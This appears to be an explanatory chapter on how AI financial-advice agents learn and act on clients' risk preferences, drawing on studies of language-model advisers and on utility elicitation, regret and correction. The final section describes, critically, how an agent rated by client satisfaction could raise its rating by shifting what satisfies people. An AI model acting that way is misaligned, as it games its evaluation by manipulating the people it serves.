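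Ross and Lo found that language models can also rely too much on what a client says about risk. They gave four OpenAI models the profiles of 1,000 invented clients, then fitted simple statistical models to see which facts best predicted the recommended portfolios. For most of the OpenAI models, the client's self-reported risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used the facts more evenly. There is no agreed weight for each fact, but an adviser that gives a single self-report this much influence will pass on most of the error in it.

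Investor questionnaires also show a model's default attitude to risk. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave a standard investor questionnaire to three families of models. Llama scored as fairly conservative, Gemini as moderate and GPT as moderately aggressive.

A wrong profile may be worse than no profile. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants played investors whose preferences the researchers had written. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, interviewed the participants and then discussed four stocks with them. The researchers measured the correlation between each participant's final ranking of the stocks and an expert's ranking for that investor, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation.

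| What the model knew about the investor | Correlation with the expert's ranking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 |
| A profile from a successful interview | 0.48 |
| A profile from a failed interview | −0.23 |

The interview failed most often for the risk-taking investor. The model identified only 53% of that investor's preferences, hardly better than guessing, while a human expert identified 89%. The groups were small, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. The more lasting problem may be that participants rated the personalized and impersonal advisers similarly for trust and usefulness. They also said they were more willing to use an outgoing adviser than a conscientious one, although their rankings were worse after talking to the outgoing one.

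Even a correct utility function does no good if the model doesn't apply it. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) asked language models to choose working hours for people. When the models saw a score for each option and had no conflicting aim, they chose the highest-scoring option in essentially every run. When they saw only the formula for the score, they chose that option much less often. A designer who has fitted a utility function should therefore have ordinary software calculate the utilities and give the model the results.

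### Averaging and regret

An agent doesn't have to settle on one estimate. Suppose it thinks a person's g is either 1.5 or 6, with equal probability. The table shows her yearly regret on savings of £20,000, compared with the best portfolio for her true g.

| Savings in stocks | Regret if g is 1.5 | Regret if g is 6 | Average regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | £289 | £0 | £145 | £289 |
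| 41% | £185 | £46 | £116 | £185 |
| 51% | £129 | £129 | £129 | £129 |
| 103% | £0 | £1,157 | £579 | £1,157 |

If the agent wants the lowest average regret, it puts 41% of her savings in stocks. This is well below 64%, the midpoint of the two ideal portfolios, because too much risk would hurt the cautious person more than too little would hurt the bold one. If the agent wants the smallest worst-case regret, it chooses 51%. (Buchak's rule of assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude would lead to 26%, if 6 is the limit of what is reasonable.)

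*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program that advises patients on prenatal testing. The tests can detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but carry some risk of miscarriage, and patients differ greatly in how they feel about each outcome. The program starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from those of earlier patients, and narrows it as the new patient answers questions. It recommends the option with the highest expected utility, averaged over the distribution.

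The researchers tested the program on the utility functions of 51 pregnant women, using some of the functions to build the distribution and the others to represent new patients. With a looser stopping standard, the program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, although the model contained 108 possible outcomes. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. With a stricter standard, the program asked an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss was at most 0.015.

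Some individual losses were much larger than these averages. In the worst case, a patient lost 0.28 under the looser standard, more than a quarter of the distance between the worst and best outcomes. The losses were also calculated as if the women's elicited functions were their true ones, so they don't include any error in the original elicitation.

Another weakness of averaging utilities is that the result can depend on their arbitrary units. Suppose an agent gives a 70% probability to an r of 0.2 and a 30% probability to an r of 0.6, and has to choose between a sure £100 and a 50% chance of £300. If it scales both functions from 0 for nothing to 1 for £300, the gamble has the higher average utility. If it scales them from 0 for nothing to 1 for £3,000, the sure £100 has the higher average utility, although nobody can win £3,000. The savings example avoids this by measuring regret in pounds,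 but it has to assume that a pound of regret matters equally whether the person is bold or cautious.

In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues minimize the worst-case regret. Their method requires only limits on what the person's utility function could be, such as those that follow from her answers, rather than probabilities. This is useful when the agent has no earlier patients or clients to learn from.

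Its weakness is that the agent's choice depends only on the extreme possibilities. The agent would still choose 51% if it were 99% sure that her g was 1.5. If it added a g of 24 to the list, however unlikely, its choice would fall to 26%. Somebody has to decide which attitudes to include, and that decision can matter more than any of the person's answers.

### When another question is worth asking

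With 41% of her savings in stocks, the person's average regret is £116 a year. A question that revealed her g for certain would therefore be worth £116 a year, and the agent should ask it if she values the time and trouble of answering at less than that. Real answers are less reliable. If her answer pointed to the right g only 80% of the time, the question would be worth about £31 a year.

A question is worthless to an agent if no answer would change its decision. If an agent already knows that someone's r is between 0.4 and 0.6, it doesn't need a better estimate to choose between a sure £100 and a 50% chance of £300, because everyone in that range prefers the £100. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* argues more generally that an agent can safely ignore information about utility if the burden of obtaining it outweighs the improvement in the decision.

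Chajewska and colleagues' program chooses each question by the expected improvement in its recommendation. Its questions were usually well away from the point where the patient would be undecided, which should make them easier to answer. Wang and Boutilier apply the same idea to regret, looking for the questions about gambles that reduce worst-case regret fastest.

These programs usually look only one question ahead, so they can overlook two questions that would be useful together but not separately. More seriously, an agent calculates the value of asking from its own probabilities, so an overconfident agent sees little reason to ask even when it most needs to. Suppose it is 99% sure that someone's g is 1.5. It then holds almost 100% in stocks and values a question that would reveal g exactly at only £11 a year. If her g is really 6, she is losing £1,069 a year.

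### When the truth is not on the list

Averaging and minimizing regret both protect the person only against possibilities that the agent has considered. Suppose the agent allows for a g of 1.5 or 6, but hers is 12. Her best portfolio would have 13% in stocks. An agent that averages would hold 41% and cost her £311 a year. An agent that minimizes regret would hold 51% and cost her £579 a year, although it calculated a worst case of £129.

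More answers will not solve this, because the agent will become almost certain that she has the nearest attitude on its list, as in the simulations by Liu, Liu and Wei. The nearest here is a g of 6, so the agent will put 26% of her savings in stocks. That is twice the right amount for her, and she gains nothing from investing.

The list can also leave out the right kind of function. No value of g describes Beth, who values every pound equally but gives improvements less weight than their probability. The results on misspecified models of choice show that small mistakes about how someone makes decisions can cause large errors in what an agent infers.

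A designer can reduce the risk by assuming less about the shape of the curve. Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2020), in *GaSPing for Utility*, estimate a probability distribution over whole curves from a few measured points. They show that the usual practice of joining the points with straight lines can make the margin of error between them far too narrow. Their method shows the agent where on the curve it has little information. But the method starts from points that an analyst has already worked out from the person's answers. If the analyst misread Beth's caution as a curve in her utility for money, more points would make the estimate more precise without correcting that mistake.

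The agent can get some warning by predicting her next few choices. If the best function on its list keeps predicting wrongly, the agent should stop relying on the list and show her the actual options. This check works only for the kinds of choices it covers, and it would not detect the error in Beth's case if every lottery paid either one prize or nothing.

### Letting the person correct the agent

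An agent that can't rule out a wrong utility function can still let the person overrule it. At a regret of £129 a year, a mistake that she corrects after a month costs her about £11 on average. But if stocks fall by 30% during that month, holding 51% of her savings in stocks instead of 26% costs her about £1,500 more, and changing the setting afterwards doesn't recover the money. The agent should therefore ask before taking a step she couldn't undo, even if it would make a similar but reversible choice without asking.

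Being able to correct an agent also doesn't help an investor much if she can't tell that it is wrong, as many participants in Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment couldn't. A monthly statement shows her what she earned, which depends mostly on luck. She could judge the agent better if it told her in advance what its settings imply, for example that her savings could lose 15% in a year when stocks fell by 30%.

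Some firms limit corrections. Capponi and colleagues quote Wealthfront's rule that clients may change their risk score only once a month, and its advice that anyone who tries to change it more than three times in a year should find another manager. Firms set such limits because people tend to report more tolerance for risk after the market has risen and less after it has fallen. A client who changed her score each time would often buy stocks when they were expensive and sell them when they were cheap.

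Capponi and colleagues analyse how often an adviser should ask its client for information. The information goes out of date if the adviser rarely asks, but constant asking picks up the client's reactions to recent returns. Their model has a single best interval between requests, which is longer for clients who react strongly to the market and shorter for those whose circumstances change quickly.

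The model assumes that part of what a client says after a crash is bias. Alsabah and colleagues' adviser instead estimates a separate risk aversion for each kind of market and treats all of them as what the client really wants. If her reported g rises from 3 to 6 in a crash while expected returns and volatility stay the same, this adviser would sell half her stocks. Capponi and colleagues suggest keeping fixed proportions through booms and recessions, partly because stocks tend to offer a better return for their risk during recessions. You can't tell from her reports alone which approach is right, but she could settle it by deciding in a calm period how much weight the agent should give to what she says in a crash.

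### People who change

Some changes in attitude are real. Capponi and colleagues cite evidence that people become more risk averse as they age, and that changes in income or education also affect their attitudes to risk. The answers someone gave when setting up an agent at 30 may no longer describe her preferences at 50. Wang and Wong's adviser adapts a learned preference to new market conditions without asking the client each time. This saves the client effort, but the adviser can't detect a change in her preferences until she next gives it feedback. Chajewska and colleagues suggested in 2000 that a program could include the probability that someone's preferences will change, and described the idea as philosophically controversial.

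One way to do this is to let the agent become less certain as its evidence ages. Suppose it measured her g at 3 some years ago and now assigns equal probability to g still being 3 and having risen to 6. Keeping 51% in stocks would cost her £129 a year if her g has risen, and moving to 26% would cost her £64 a year if it hasn't. Average regret is lowest with 34% in stocks, and the agent can keep that share until she answers a few new questions.

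The agent may itself cause the change. Suppose it invests boldly for someone, the market rises, and she grows more comfortable with risk. Her reported g falls from 3 to 2, so the agent raises the share of her money in stocks from 51% to 77%. Alsabah and colleagues report that Betterment's clients tended to take more risk after strong markets. The agent can also prevent a change. If it has always kept someone's savings in a safe account, she never finds out how she would feel about a loss, and her cautious answers seem to confirm that the agent was right.

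Such influence isn't always bad. Someone who has lived through a fall and a recovery may understand her own attitude better than she did when she filled in the questionnaire. Wang and Wong think an adviser should help clients understand their own attitudes to risk. The danger is greater when a company judges the agent by how satisfied people are with its choices, because the agent can then get a better rating by changing what satisfies them. Zhang and colleagues cite research on how recommendation systems can affect the preferences they are supposed to serve.

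The old and new functions can each rank their own portfolio higher, so neither provides a neutral way to assess the change. With a g of 3, the person would lose a quarter of her gain by moving from 51% to 26% in stocks, while with a g of 6 she would lose all of it by staying at 51%. An agent that always follows the latest function has an incentive to produce one that is easy to satisfy, and an agent that always follows the first ignores whatever she has learned since. The agent can instead keep her earlier answers, show them to her beside the new ones, and tell her how its own choices may have contributed to the difference. She can then decide which attitude it should act on before it changes her portfolio.
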